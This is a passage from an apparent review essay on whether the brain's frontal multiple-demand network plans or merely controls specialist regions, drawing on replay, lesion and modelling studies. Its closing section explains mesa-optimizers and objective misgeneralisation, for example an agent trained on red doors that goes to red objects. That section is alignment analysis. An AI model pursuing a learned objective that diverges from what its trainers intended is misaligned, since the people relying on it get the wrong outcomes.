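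This is good evidence that the hippocampus can put together a route before the rat runs it. But the arena had no barriers, so a rat that knew where home was could head straight for it. Pfeiffer and Foster leave open whether replay can find the best path around obstacles, which would be a better test of search.

### Which steps are worth replaying?

A planner can't imagine every possible path, so it has to choose. *Exploring replay* describes a rule that the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018. In their theory, replaying a step updates the brain's estimate of how good that step is, by adding the reward it brings to the estimated value of the place it leads to. The benefit of replaying the step is its *gain* multiplied by its *need*:

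- Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect each time it visits the place, because the new estimate leads it to choose better there.
- Need is the number of times the animal expects to visit the place, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose a rat can replay a step at either of two junctions. At both, it currently goes left, which has a value of 0.4. Each replay would show that going right is better than the rat had thought. A visit to a junction counts for 10% less with each step further into the future.

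| | Near junction | Far junction |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going right, after the replay | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gain | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Distance and chance of a visit | 1 step, certain | 2 steps, 25% |
| Need | 0.9 | 0.25 × 0.9² ≈ 0.2 |
| Gain × need | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The far junction scores slightly higher, although the rat will probably never get there. If the replay had instead shown that going left was worth 0.9, the gain would have been zero, because the rat already goes left. By this rule, a surprise is worth replaying only if it changes a decision.

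The rule also explains why replays run in two directions. When a rat finds an unexpected reward, the step that led to it has a high gain. Updating that step raises the gain of the step before it, and so on, so the replay runs backwards from the reward. Before a run, need matters more and is highest for the places just ahead, so the replay runs forwards. Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki had found this pattern in rats running along a track, where 841 of 887 forward replays came before a run and 395 of 464 reverse replays came after one. The rule also predicts replays of places to avoid, since learning that a path leads to a shock changes what the rat does.

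The rule is incomplete as an account of planning, because the gain of a replay depends on how much it will change the estimate, which the brain can't know without doing the replay. Mattar and Daw offer the rule as a description of ideal behaviour and leave open how the brain might approximate it. They also suggest that the updated values are stored outside the hippocampus, in connections from the cortex to the striatum. In that case, the hippocampus would supply the steps but not store their values.

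### Replays of old goals

In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) designed a task to separate where a rat would go next from where it had often found food. Four rats learned a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. After a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the large reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it. Before each choice, the rat had to keep its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to replay its options.

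While the rats were searching for the new goal, the previous goal accounted for about 20% of the replays of arms before a choice, even though the rats had stopped going there. If they had replayed the eight arms at random, each would have accounted for 12.5%. Only two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to choose more often than chance, and on average that arm was replayed less than once per trial. After finding the new goal, the rats still replayed the old one more than any other arm.

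Replay also did not predict mistakes. Rats replayed the correct arm at least as often before an error as before a correct choice, and a statistical model did no better than chance at using the replays to tell errors from correct choices. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay protects memories of places that have often been rewarding or that the rat hasn't visited lately. They suggest that planning uses these memories later, perhaps through the rapid sequences that place cells produce while a rat is moving.

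This is hard to reconcile with the gain-times-need rule, because the arm a rat is about to enter has a high need. Gillespie and colleagues add that the rats changed their behaviour within a few trials of the goal moving, much faster than their replays changed, so the replays probably weren't updating the values that guided the rats' choices.

They also offer another explanation of Pfeiffer and Foster's results. The rat had been rewarded at the home well many times, so replay would favour it anyway, and a tendency not to replay the most recent path would make replays look more like the next one. This convincingly explains the frequent replays of home, but it is less convincing for trips to other places, where replays followed the rat's next route even though it didn't lead to the most frequently rewarded well.

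The two tasks may have had different demands. In the eight-arm maze, the rat had to remember which arm had held a reward, but it didn't have to work out how to get there. Results in people support the idea that replay depends on the task. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had taken less often recently, as Gillespie's account predicts.

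Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, allows that some replay may be a by-product of the way groups of hippocampal cells are already connected. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) shows that replay can arise with little planning. In its model, replays depend on how strong each experience was, how similar it is to the last one replayed, and a temporary block on repeating it. A new route in a replay is therefore not enough to show that the hippocampus was planning a route.

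### Planning with a damaged hippocampus

Recordings can't show whether planning requires the hippocampus. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019) tested 19 healthy people and 19 people who'd had the front of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. The surgery had removed an average of 63% of the hippocampus in patients treated on the right side and 54% in those treated on the left.

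In each of 200 rounds of a game, participants chose one of two spaceships. One flew to a purple planet 70% of the time and to a red planet 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. On the planet they chose one of two aliens, whose chances of giving a reward changed slowly.

Rounds with an unusual flight help show whether a person is planning. Suppose someone picks the ship that usually goes to the purple planet, lands on the red one, and gets a reward. A person who repeats successful choices will take the same ship again, while a person who plans will switch to the other ship, because it reaches the red planet 70% of the time. Healthy people mixed the two strategies, but patients relied less on planning and more on repeating what had worked.

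The difference in strategy was only just significant (p = 0.043), but a more detailed model of people's choices gave a similar result. Patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus also planned less, even after the researchers accounted for the total amount of tissue removed. Healthy participants who planned more were also better at remembering locations relative to the boundaries of a virtual arena. This link was weaker in the patients, as expected if both abilities depend on the hippocampus.

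The surgery also removed some of the surrounding cortex, and the patients still had one intact hippocampus. The game requires looking only one flight ahead. It is best at showing whether people use knowledge of how their actions lead to outcomes, so the damage could have impaired that knowledge rather than the search that draws on it.

Evidence from navigation fits this interpretation. Pishdadian, Coutrot and colleagues found that people with amnesia from hippocampal damage could still find their way through virtual environments that made few demands on new memories (*Combining patient-lesion and big data approaches to reveal hippocampal contributions*, 2024). *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals without a working hippocampus can take new routes to a goal that stays in one place. The hippocampus may matter most for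 learning a map, or for planning with one that is still new.

### Future moves in the frontal cortex

In 2006 Hajime Mushiake and colleagues published recordings from monkeys that planned how to move a cursor through a maze in several steps. While the monkeys waited to start, neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex signalled the coming moves, including the later ones. These neurons represented where the cursor would go rather than the arm movements needed to move it. In the primary motor cortex, most neurons represented the arm movements.

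This is some of the best evidence for the problem-solver reading, because neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex represented a whole sequence of moves before the first one was made. They represented the moves as steps in the problem rather than as muscle movements. But these neurons might have been storing a route they had received from elsewhere.

Mione, Achterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of an extended frontal lobe network in goal-subgoal problem solving*, recorded from four frontal regions that they consider likely equivalents of human MD regions while monkeys solved a maze on a screen. The regions seemed to specialize in different parts of the problem:

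| Region | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex | Strong signals for what was on the screen and the current state, and an early signal for the move |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | The most stable signal for the goal |
| Dorsal premotor cortex | An early signal for the move |
| Insula and orbitofrontal cortex | A response when the monkey revised a route it had prepared |

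All four regions also shared an abstract code for the monkey's progress through the problem. Mione, Achterberg and colleagues conclude that the codes in this network together build a "structured control program", an idea Duncan proposed in 2010. Holding the goal and tracking progress are control functions, while choosing the move and revising the route are closer to problem solving. The early signals for the move make the ventrolateral and premotor regions plausible places for that choice. But the study covered only the frontal lobe, so the answer could have appeared first in a parietal region or the hippocampus.

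Whether these results apply to people depends on how well the monkey regions match the human ones. In the 2026 maze study by Mione and colleagues, two monkeys did a simpler version of the task that people did in the scanner, with every goal two moves away. As in people, the maze produced more activity than the control task on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, in the insula and in the caudate nucleus. But in the lateral frontal cortex, the monkeys had one large active patch, while people had several separate ones. Only one monkey showed the parietal activity seen in people.

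With two animals, it is hard to tell which of these differences are between species and which are between individuals. The combined scans also showed no extra activity on the ventrolateral surface of the frontal lobe, although the neurons that signalled the move early in the recordings were in ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. One monkey's activity did spread into that area when the researchers analysed it separately. A region can also carry a clear signal without being more active overall.

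### Two models of how the brain could plan

One way to reconcile the evidence is for the two structures to share the work. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, model the prefrontal cortex as a recurrent network, an artificial neural network whose activity at one moment influences its activity at the next. The network learns by trial and error to find a goal in a maze, and at every point it can either move or think:

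1. The network receives its current position and the layout of the maze.
2. If it chooses to think, the model imagines a sequence of moves, drawn from the ones the network would be likely to make, and predicts where they lead. Jensen and colleagues compare these imagined sequences to hippocampal replays.
3. The network receives the imagined moves as a new input, along with whether they reached the goal.
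4. This input changes the network's activity, so it may now prefer a different move.
5. The network chooses again whether to move or to think.

Thinking takes time that the network could use to move, so it learns to think only when this is likely to save more time than it takes. Suppose an imagined sequence takes 0.1 seconds and has a 25% chance of revealing a route that is 1.2 seconds shorter. It saves 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 seconds on average, more than the 0.1 seconds used. In a familiar maze, where the network already takes the shortest route, imagining a sequence would save nothing. The network's choices about when to think resembled the variation in how long people paused before moving, and its imagined sequences resembled replays recorded from rats.

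Planning in this model involves both parts. The prefrontal network controls when to search, shapes the candidates and acts on the results, while the hippocampal part works out where each candidate leads. The prefrontal network does more than set attention and rules, since its own preferences generate the candidates. But it would do much worse without a specialized part that can simulate the maze.

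In 2025 Jensen, Timothy Behrens and colleagues proposed a different model, in which the prefrontal cortex finds the path without any replay. Their network has separate neurons for being at each place at each future moment. Suppose a start S leads to A and B, A leads to the goal G, and B is a dead end. The network can find a two-move route as follows:

1. The current position activates the neuron for "at S now", and the goal activates the neuron for "at G after two moves".
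2. Connections between neurons match the layout of the maze, so each neuron supports the neurons for adjacent places one moment earlier or later. "At A after one move" receives support from both S and G, for a total of 2. "At B after one move" receives support only from S, for a total of 1.
3. Neurons for different places at the same moment suppress one another, so A silences B.
4. Activity settles into the sequence S, A, G, and the animal moves to A.

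This network compares all the possible routes at once instead of trying them in turn. It is still searching, because it proposes candidates, scores them against a goal and keeps the best. Jensen, Behrens and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks on planning tasks and found that they learned much the same solution. If the MD network works like this, the problem-solver reading is right about planning.

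The two models make different predictions about the moments before a decision. If the prefrontal cortex relies on imagined sequences, hippocampal replays should come first and then change prefrontal activity. If the prefrontal cortex finds the route itself, signals for the later moves should develop together with signals for the first one, even when no replay occurs. The neurons Mushiake recorded signalled several future moves before the first one. The second model would produce this pattern, but the first could too, because the network has to remember a route once it has found a good one.

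### Which part of the prefrontal cortex?

Both models refer to "the prefrontal cortex", but the MD network includes only some of it. Much of the evidence linking prefrontal cortex to planning comes from medial and orbitofrontal areas, on the inner and lower surfaces of the frontal lobe, which lie mostly outside the MD network. One example is the study in which people worked out how blocks make a silhouette. So evidence that the prefrontal cortex plans, including evidence from people with frontal damage, isn't necessarily evidence that the MD network does.

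The same problem affects the evidence from rats. Gillespie and colleagues discuss an experiment by Shin and colleagues, in which the hippocampus replayed a rat's options without favouring the one it would choose. But activity in the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex was more closely coordinated during replays of the path the rat was about to take. This might mean that the hippocampus proposes paths and the prefrontal cortex selects one. Gillespie and colleagues doubt this interpretation because the coordination appeared only once the rats had fully learned the task, when replays were rare. Even if the interpretation is right, the selection would happen in a region with no clear counterpart in the human MD network.

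The case that the MD network plans therefore rests mainly on recordings from the lateral frontal cortex of monkeys. The responses of the insula and orbitofrontal cortex to revised routes are harder to attribute to the network, because the human MD network includes part of the insula but excludes most of the orbitofrontal cortex.

### Attention and what people plan over

Even if other regions do the planning, a controller could strongly influence it by choosing which parts of the problem they consider. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, studied this using mazes with several obstacles. They built on a theory by Mark Ho and colleagues called *value-guided construal*, in which people plan with a simplified version of a maze that leaves out obstacles they don't need to consider. The best version has the highest value,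 which is the usefulness of the resulting plan minus the effort of keeping the included obstacles in mind.

For example, suppose that each move and each obstacle in the simplified maze adds 1 point, and that a lower total is better. A person who ignores all the obstacles runs into a wall and needs 14 moves, for a total of 14. Someone who considers only that wall needs 10 moves, for a total of 11. Considering a second obstacle far from the route still leaves 10 moves and raises the total to 12, so it is best to plan with only the first wall in mind.

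To find the best version of the maze, the theory's procedure makes a plan for each of the 2⁷ = 128 ways to include or leave out seven obstacles. That is more work than planning once with the full maze, so people probably use a shortcut. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues proposed that the shortcut is spatial attention, which tends to take in whatever is near the thing a person is attending to.

The researchers reanalysed two of Ho's experiments and ran a new one. After each maze, people reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. People who were more aware of an obstacle also tended to be more aware of its two nearest neighbours (regression weights of 0.26 and 0.29) and less aware of the two furthest away (−0.13 each). If people had followed the theory exactly, their awareness of an obstacle would have depended only on whether it mattered for the route. The pattern remained after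 accounting for the theory's predictions, and it also appeared when people had to plan the whole route before moving.

People were better at leaving out irrelevant obstacles when all the relevant ones were on the same side of the screen. The researchers expected this because attention can favour one half of the visual field. People whose awareness spread most to neighbouring obstacles also tended to have the simplest mental versions of the maze, with high awareness of some obstacles and little of the rest.

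People gave their reports after finishing the maze, so the reports may partly reflect what they noticed while carrying out a plan. But the side the obstacles were on had an effect, which suggests that attention limits what goes into the plan rather than only following the plan. If so, a system that directs attention can determine which routes a person considers without generating or comparing any of them.

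The experiments did not measure brain activity, so they don't show which regions direct attention during planning. In Mione's scans of people solving mazes, the neighbouring dorsal attention network was strongly active along with the core MD regions. The researchers think this activity reflected the maze's visual and spatial content. Selecting obstacles might therefore depend on the dorsal attention network as much as on the MD network.

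## What brain damage takes away

Brain damage from strokes and tumours can show that people need a region to do a task. Scans and recordings can show only that the region is active during the task, or that its activity carries information about the task. Shallice and Cipolotti (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, give language as an example. Scans often show activity on both sides of the brain when people use language, yet of more than 1,200 people who had lost language abilities after damage to one side, only 4% had damage on the right.

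The Stroop task is a similar case. Brain scans led Miller and Cohen to suggest that the anterior cingulate cortex detects the conflict between a word's meaning and its ink colour. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (*Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, 2024) studied 176 patients and found that poor Stroop scores were associated with damage to the left lateral frontal cortex, but not with damage to the anterior cingulate. The damage covered the anterior cingulate well enough to show that another task, listing words, depends on it. The result fits Miller and Cohen's account of the lateral prefrontal cortex and counts against their suggestion about conflict detection.

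Damage to the MD network should lower fluid intelligence whether the network is a general problem solver or only a controller, because solving a new problem takes both control and search. If it is only a controller, patients should still be able to compare shapes, judge a move or think of possibilities once somebody else has set the rule and picked out the relevant part of the problem. If the network itself proposes and scores possible solutions, patients should do badly at these tasks whatever the content, even with that help.

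### MD damage and fluid intelligence

MD and language regions lie side by side in the frontal lobe. Some theorists regard language as the basis of complex thought, so the loss of fluid intelligence after frontal damage could come from damage to language regions. To separate the effects of damage to each system, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 people whose brain damage was at least two years old. They used scans of 63 healthy people doing a spatial memory task to calculate the share of people with an MD response in each voxel, and scans of 220 healthy people reading to calculate the share with a language response. For each patient, they then added up the shares for each system over the damaged voxels.

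Suppose two patients have each lost 10 cm³ of tissue. If 60% of healthy people have an MD response throughout the area one patient lost, that patient's MD-weighted damage is 6 cm³. If 5% do throughout the area the other patient lost, the weighted damage is 0.5 cm³.

Woolgar and colleagues estimated how much fluid intelligence each patient had lost by comparing the patient's scores on two problem-solving tests with the scores expected from their age and reading ability. Brain damage usually affects reading ability less than problem solving. The researchers also measured verbal fluency by asking patients to list words beginning with F, A and S, and removed the part of this score that correlated with fluid intelligence. A negative correlation between damage and score means that patients with more damage tended to do worse.

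| | Change in fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| MD-weighted damage | −0.304 | 0.171 (not significant) |
| Language-weighted damage | 0.043 (not significant) | −0.275 |

Squaring the correlation of −0.304 shows that MD damage accounts for about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients lost. Some of the other 91% is error. In healthy people, age and reading ability explained only about half the variation in test scores, so the estimates of patients' abilities before injury are rough. The MD map is also an average, so it won't match any one patient's network exactly. But Woolgar and colleagues accept that other regions and the white matter, the fibres that connect regions, may contribute too. The correlation is good evidence that the network matters for fluid intelligence, but it doesn't show how much.

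The result for language is a little weaker than it looks because Woolgar and colleagues left out people with obvious language disorders, who would probably have had the worst damage to language regions. But the remaining patients varied enough for language damage to predict fluency, so the study could have detected an effect of similar size on fluid intelligence.

Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, found a stronger link in 32 patients. The correlation between MD damage and IQ on a fluid intelligence test was −0.53, so damage accounted for 28% of the variation in IQ. Without the nine patients who were also among Woolgar's 80, the correlation was −0.39, and damage accounted for 15%.

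The same patients did tasks that were closer to everyday life. In one, they imagined a job interview at a hotel and had nine minutes to spread evenly over three sorting jobs, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order. The score was the total number of seconds by which they missed the target of three minutes per job. Patients were off by 335 seconds on average and healthy people by 158, and differences in fluid intelligence did not explain the gap. MD damage did not predict performance on this task, on questions about everyday situations, or on switching tasks after a long run of one.

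Smith and colleagues suggest that everyday tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them. Their sample was so small that only correlations of about 0.38 or more would have been significant, so the 0.23 correlation between MD damage and poor scores on the hotel task could be real. If MD damage really makes little difference to the task, that is a problem for the controller reading as well as the problem-solver reading, because the sorting is easy and the hard part is remembering to move on, which requires keeping an overall goal in mind.

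### A network in the right frontal lobe?

A group in London that includes Lisa Cipolotti and Tim Shallice disputes the link between MD damage and fluid intelligence. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave 12 Raven's matrices problems to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, gave 247 patients two other reasoning tests. In the analogy test, people chose which of two sets of numbers followed the same rule as a sample set. For example, 1, 2, 3 is more like 5, 6, 7 than 6, 5, 7. In the deduction test, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. Some pairs of statements didn't contain enough information to decide. For example, "Chris gets better grades than Helen" and "Chris gets better grades than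 Dorothy" don't show whether Helen gets better grades than Dorothy.

| Group | Raven's (out of 12) | Analogies correct | Open deductions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.7 | 79% | 76% |
| Damage behind the frontal lobes | 8.1 | 77% | 71% |
| Left frontal damage | 7.7 | 73% | 66% |
| Right frontal damage | 6.5 | 63% | 48% |

Guessing would give a score of 50% on the analogies and the deductions, so patients with right frontal damage were at chance on the open deductions. Patients with left frontal damage and those with right frontal damage did not differ reliably on deductions with a definite answer. Damage behind the frontal lobes made no significant difference to any score in the table.

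To find the critical regions, both studies used a method that distinguishes whether damaged areas seem related because the task needs both or because the same stroke or tumour tends to damage both. All three tests depended mainly on the right frontal lobe, though on partly different areas of it. The Raven's result is not an independent replication, because 116 of the 181 patients who took that test in the 2025 study were also in the 2022 study.

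Cipolotti and colleagues also tested the MD network directly. Patients with MD damage did no worse on Raven's than patients without it, and the extent of the damage did not predict scores. These findings are weaker evidence against Woolgar's result than they seem, partly because only 23 patients had no MD damage, against 153 who did. Cipolotti's group also measured extent as the percentage of the damaged area inside the network. By that measure, a patient who lost 2 cm³ entirely inside the network has an extent of 100%, while one who lost 40 cm³, half of it inside, has an extent of 50% despite losing ten times as much MD tissue. By Woolgar's measure, the second patient would be far worse off.

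The London results are more convincing about where in the network damage matters. The critical right frontal areas include parts of the middle and inferior frontal gyri, where several MD patches lie. When the researchers examined the pieces of the MD map separately, only one, in the right frontal lobe, predicted Raven's scores. Woolgar's group had earlier reported a strong correlation between parietal MD damage and fluid intelligence, but in only nine parietal patients. The London group found almost no correlation in a larger sample. However, the London study excluded people with spatial neglect, a failure to notice one side of space that often follows right parietal damage, so it may have missed some of the worst parietal cases.

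A third map differs from those of both groups. In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) combined up to 23 tests into a single measure of general ability in 473 patients. Low scores were mainly associated with damage where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and with broken connections between left frontal, temporal and parietal areas. General ability is broader than fluid intelligence, and about half the tests were verbal, which may explain part of the difference. The London group also excluded people with language impairments, whose damage is usually on the left.

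The maps may also be less precise than they look. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (2026) notes that damage to the cortex and damage to white matter are hard to tell apart because they tend to occur together. A stroke beneath the parietal lobe could lower fluid intelligence by cutting off the frontal lobe, and a map might place the problem in either lobe.

### Separate frontal processes

Shallice and Cipolotti accept much of the view that the MD network is a controller. In their account, a lower-level system runs routine actions, and a "supervisory system" in the prefrontal cortex strengthens the right action when routine fails. They say this role is similar to the one Duncan gives the MD network. They disagree with him mainly about whether it is one system, and they use evidence from patients to divide it into separate processes.

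Damage to the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes slows people down even on very simple tasks. In one reaction-time task, these patients took 821 milliseconds, compared with 607 for healthy people and between 533 and 643 for other frontal patients. Shallice and Cipolotti attribute this to a loss of "energisation", the process that starts control and keeps it going. Damage to the outer surface of the left frontal lobe makes people worse at switching between tasks, which Shallice and Cipolotti link to setting tasks up. Mole and colleagues propose that a left frontal network forms the mental programme for a task, such as a calculation with several stages, though they call their evidence preliminary.

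Right lateral damage affects monitoring. In one experiment, a warning signal came three to seven seconds before the stimulus. Healthy people responded 30 to 40 milliseconds faster after long waits than after short ones, because the stimulus became more likely the longer they waited. Patients with right lateral damage were slower after long waits, as if they had not kept track of whether the stimulus had come yet. When the wait was always the same length, they responded normally.

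Left frontal patients did worse than right frontal patients on the Stroop task and on listing words, while right frontal patients did worse on Raven's. This would be unexpected if fluid intelligence were one ability that the whole network supports equally, because damage on either side should then lower scores on all these tests by similar amounts. An earlier study by the London group found that left but not right frontal damage lowered scores on a verbal test of fluid intelligence. But the pattern varies between samples. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (2018) found no difference between left and right frontal patients on its fluid intelligence test, although left frontal patients again did worse on the Stroop task and on listing words.

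Duncan's group also has evidence for a common ability. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, people have to work out a sorting rule from feedback and drop it when it changes. Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010) found in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* that loss of fluid intelligence entirely explains frontal patients' poor scores on this test. The two sets of results are compatible if the network's parts work together on most hard tasks but each contributes more to some than to others, much as scans of healthy people suggest. They are harder to reconcile with the view that the parts are interchangeable.

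### Knowing a rule without following it

The most striking evidence that frontal damage disrupts control is goal neglect, in which patients break a rule they understand. In the best-known experiment, published by Duncan and others in 1996, people watched two streams of letters and digits side by side and read out the letters on one side. Late in each trial, a plus or minus sign showed which side to watch next. Many patients with frontal damage ignored the sign, although they could say what it meant. Some healthy people with low fluid intelligence did the same. Duncan and colleagues link goal neglect to the MD network partly because activity in its regions builds up as people receive more instructions for a task.

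A related disorder is utilisation behaviour. Shallice and Cipolotti describe patients who see a pack of cards and start dealing, though no one has asked them to, or even after someone has asked them to do something else. Guided activation theory would predict this behaviour when the bias signal is lost.

In both disorders, patients can still understand instructions and carry out actions, but the instructions no longer determine which action they take. Damage to either a controller or a problem solver could have this effect, because on both readings the network holds the goal and the current step. Goal neglect is therefore not evidence about whether the network also does the proposing and scoring. Patients with severe goal neglect also tend to have large frontal lesions that extend well beyond the MD regions.

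### Planning and coming up with options

The Tower of London, which Shallice introduced in 1982, tests planning more directly. It resembles the Tower of Hanoi, but uses three beads of equal size and different colours, on pegs that hold three, two and one. The beads can be arranged in 36 ways, and the player has to reach a target arrangement in a set number of moves. Shallice found that patients with left frontal damage did worst.

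Patients could fail this test without losing the ability to work out a sequence of moves. They might lose track of the plan, or give in to an obvious but wrong choice, such as leaving the small disc on the goal peg in the Tower of Hanoi. Simple forgetting is a less likely cause, because patients with lateral frontal damage did no worse than healthy people in any of the eight studies of memory for digits and four of memory for positions that Shallice and Cipolotti cite. A low score shows that planning suffered but not which part of it, as with the patients who planned less after losing part of the hippocampus.

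Fluency tests come closer to isolating how people propose options, because people have to produce as many as they can. Shallice and Cipolotti describe a study by Robinson and colleagues in which 40 patients with frontal damage did eight fluency tasks. Patients with left lateral damage listed only about half as many words as patients with right lateral damage, but did as well as them at drawing designs and thinking of uses for a brick. Losing a general-purpose generator of options should have affected all of these tasks. A loss confined to words fits the controller reading better, since on that reading specialist regions propose the options.

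Robinson's patient ANG had damage in the left inferior frontal gyrus. She could describe all 34 simple scenes she was shown, but could make up a sentence containing a given common word, such as "sea", for only 14 of 28 words. Shallice and Cipolotti think her difficulty came from the large number of possible sentences. Another patient with a milder form of the same disorder scored above average on Raven's matrices, so a person can have trouble making up sentences and still solve abstract problems.

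However, patients with damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes did badly on all eight fluency tasks. Part of the MD network lies there, and the problem-solver reading would predict this result if that part generates options of every kind. Shallice and Cipolotti's explanation, a loss of energisation, seems better because damage in this area also slows people on reaction-time tasks, which don't require generating options. But the area could still contain a general option generator, since the same damage could remove both that and energisation.

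The fluency results favour the controller reading, but in those tasks people produce easy options one after another, with little need to judge them against a goal. The matrix items in two layouts could provide a better test. If separating the parts of a problem helped patients with MD damage as much as it helped healthy adults with low fluid intelligence, the patients would probably have lost the ability to pick out one part at a time but could still solve each part. If the amount of MD damage still predicted errors on the separated items, the network would be needed for the comparison itself. Researchers could run a similar test with the Tower of London by telling patients the next subgoal on half of the problems.

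## Whether a learned controller of specialist modules counts as a mesa-optimizer

Even if the multiple-demand (MD) network only controls other regions, as the fluency results from patients suggest, the brain could still be a precedent for an internal optimizer. A controller has to choose which specialist to use, and it could do so by searching for the best one. Whether that makes it an optimizer depends on the definition, and alignment researchers have proposed several.

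### The definition from 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Good results alone are not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

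Training a neural network is also a search, because the training algorithm keeps adjusting the network's connections to improve a score. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the *base optimizer* and the score the *base objective*. If the trained network runs a search of its own, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best, they call it a *mesa-optimizer* (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). The standard it uses to compare plans is its *mesa-objective*.

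No one writes the mesa-objective directly, so training can produce any objective that scores well, including one that differs from the base objective in ways that show up only later. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, so aiming for doors and aiming for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that had learned to aim for red things would skilfully go to the wrong place.

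Hubinger and colleagues illustrate mesa-optimization by treating evolution, roughly, as a base optimizer that selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out behaviour that evolution has already selected. Human brains also plan toward goals of their own, so people do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers, and things that work against passing on their genes, such as deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that mesa-optimizers can exist. They also stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. A brain that planned with the hippocampus while the MD network only directed attention would therefore still count as a mesa-optimizer.

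### A controller with three modules

Suppose a delivery robot has three specialist modules, one for climbing stairs, one for using the lift and one for driving up a long ramp. A learned controller picks a module for each delivery. It could work in either of two ways:

- In version A, the *lookup controller*, training has produced a table that lists a module for each situation. The controller uses the first row that fits.
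- In version B, the *predicting controller*, training has produced a model of how long each module takes. The stairs take 2 minutes, or 6 with a heavy parcel. The lift takes 3 minutes and needs power. The ramp always takes 5 minutes. The controller predicts all three times and picks the shortest.

Training covers the first four situations below, and the fifth is new.

| Situation | Stairs | Lift | Ramp | Lookup controller | Predicting controller |
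|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 2 min | 3 min | 5 min | Stairs | Stairs |
| Heavy parcel | 6 min | 3 min | 5 min | Lift | Lift |
| Power cut, stairs closed | No | No | 5 min | Ramp | Ramp |
| Power cut | 2 min | No | 5 min | Stairs | Stairs |
| Heavy parcel, power cut | 6 min | No | 5 min | **Lift** | **Ramp** |

The controllers make the same choices throughout training, so they earn the same score. When a heavy parcel has to be moved during a power cut, the lookup controller uses the row for heavy parcels and sends the robot to a lift that isn't running. The predicting controller combines what it has learned about parcels and power, and picks the ramp.

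Only the predicting controller meets the 2019 definition, because it compares three candidates by their predicted times and picks the best. The lookup controller maps each situation directly to a module. Like the bottle cap, it performs well because of an earlier search, in this case training.

Behaviour alone doesn't always distinguish a lookup table from a predicting controller. Three yes-or-no conditions (heavy parcel, power cut, closed stairs) allow 2³ = 8 situations, so an eight-row table could match the predicting controller every time. With 20 conditions, the table would need 2²⁰ rows, about a million, while the predicting controller would only have to learn how each condition affects each module, provided the effects add up.

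A search over three modules is very small, but the definition of a mesa-optimizer sets no minimum size. A mesa-optimizer therefore need not be the general-purpose optimizer that some alignment researchers expect. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search methods carry over to the real world.

### Optimizing over control signals

One theory of the brain gives it something like the predicting controller. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, address the question that guided activation theory left open, which is how the brain chooses a control signal. A signal has an identity, such as "name the ink", and an intensity. They propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of which belongs to the MD network, chooses the signal, and that the lateral prefrontal cortex carries it out. The best signal is the one with the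 highest expected value of control (EVC):

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The formula multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and subtracts the cost of the mental effort, which rises with the intensity of the signal. Suppose that someone earns 10 cents for each ink colour named correctly in the Stroop task, and nothing for an error. With made-up probabilities and costs, the calculation could go as follows:

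| Intensity | Chance of a correct answer | Cost of effort | EVC for a 10-cent reward | EVC for a 30-cent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.60 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 18 − 1 = 17 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 2 | 8.5 − 2 = **6.5** | 25.5 − 2 = 23.5 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 4 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 | 28.5 − 4 = **24.5** |

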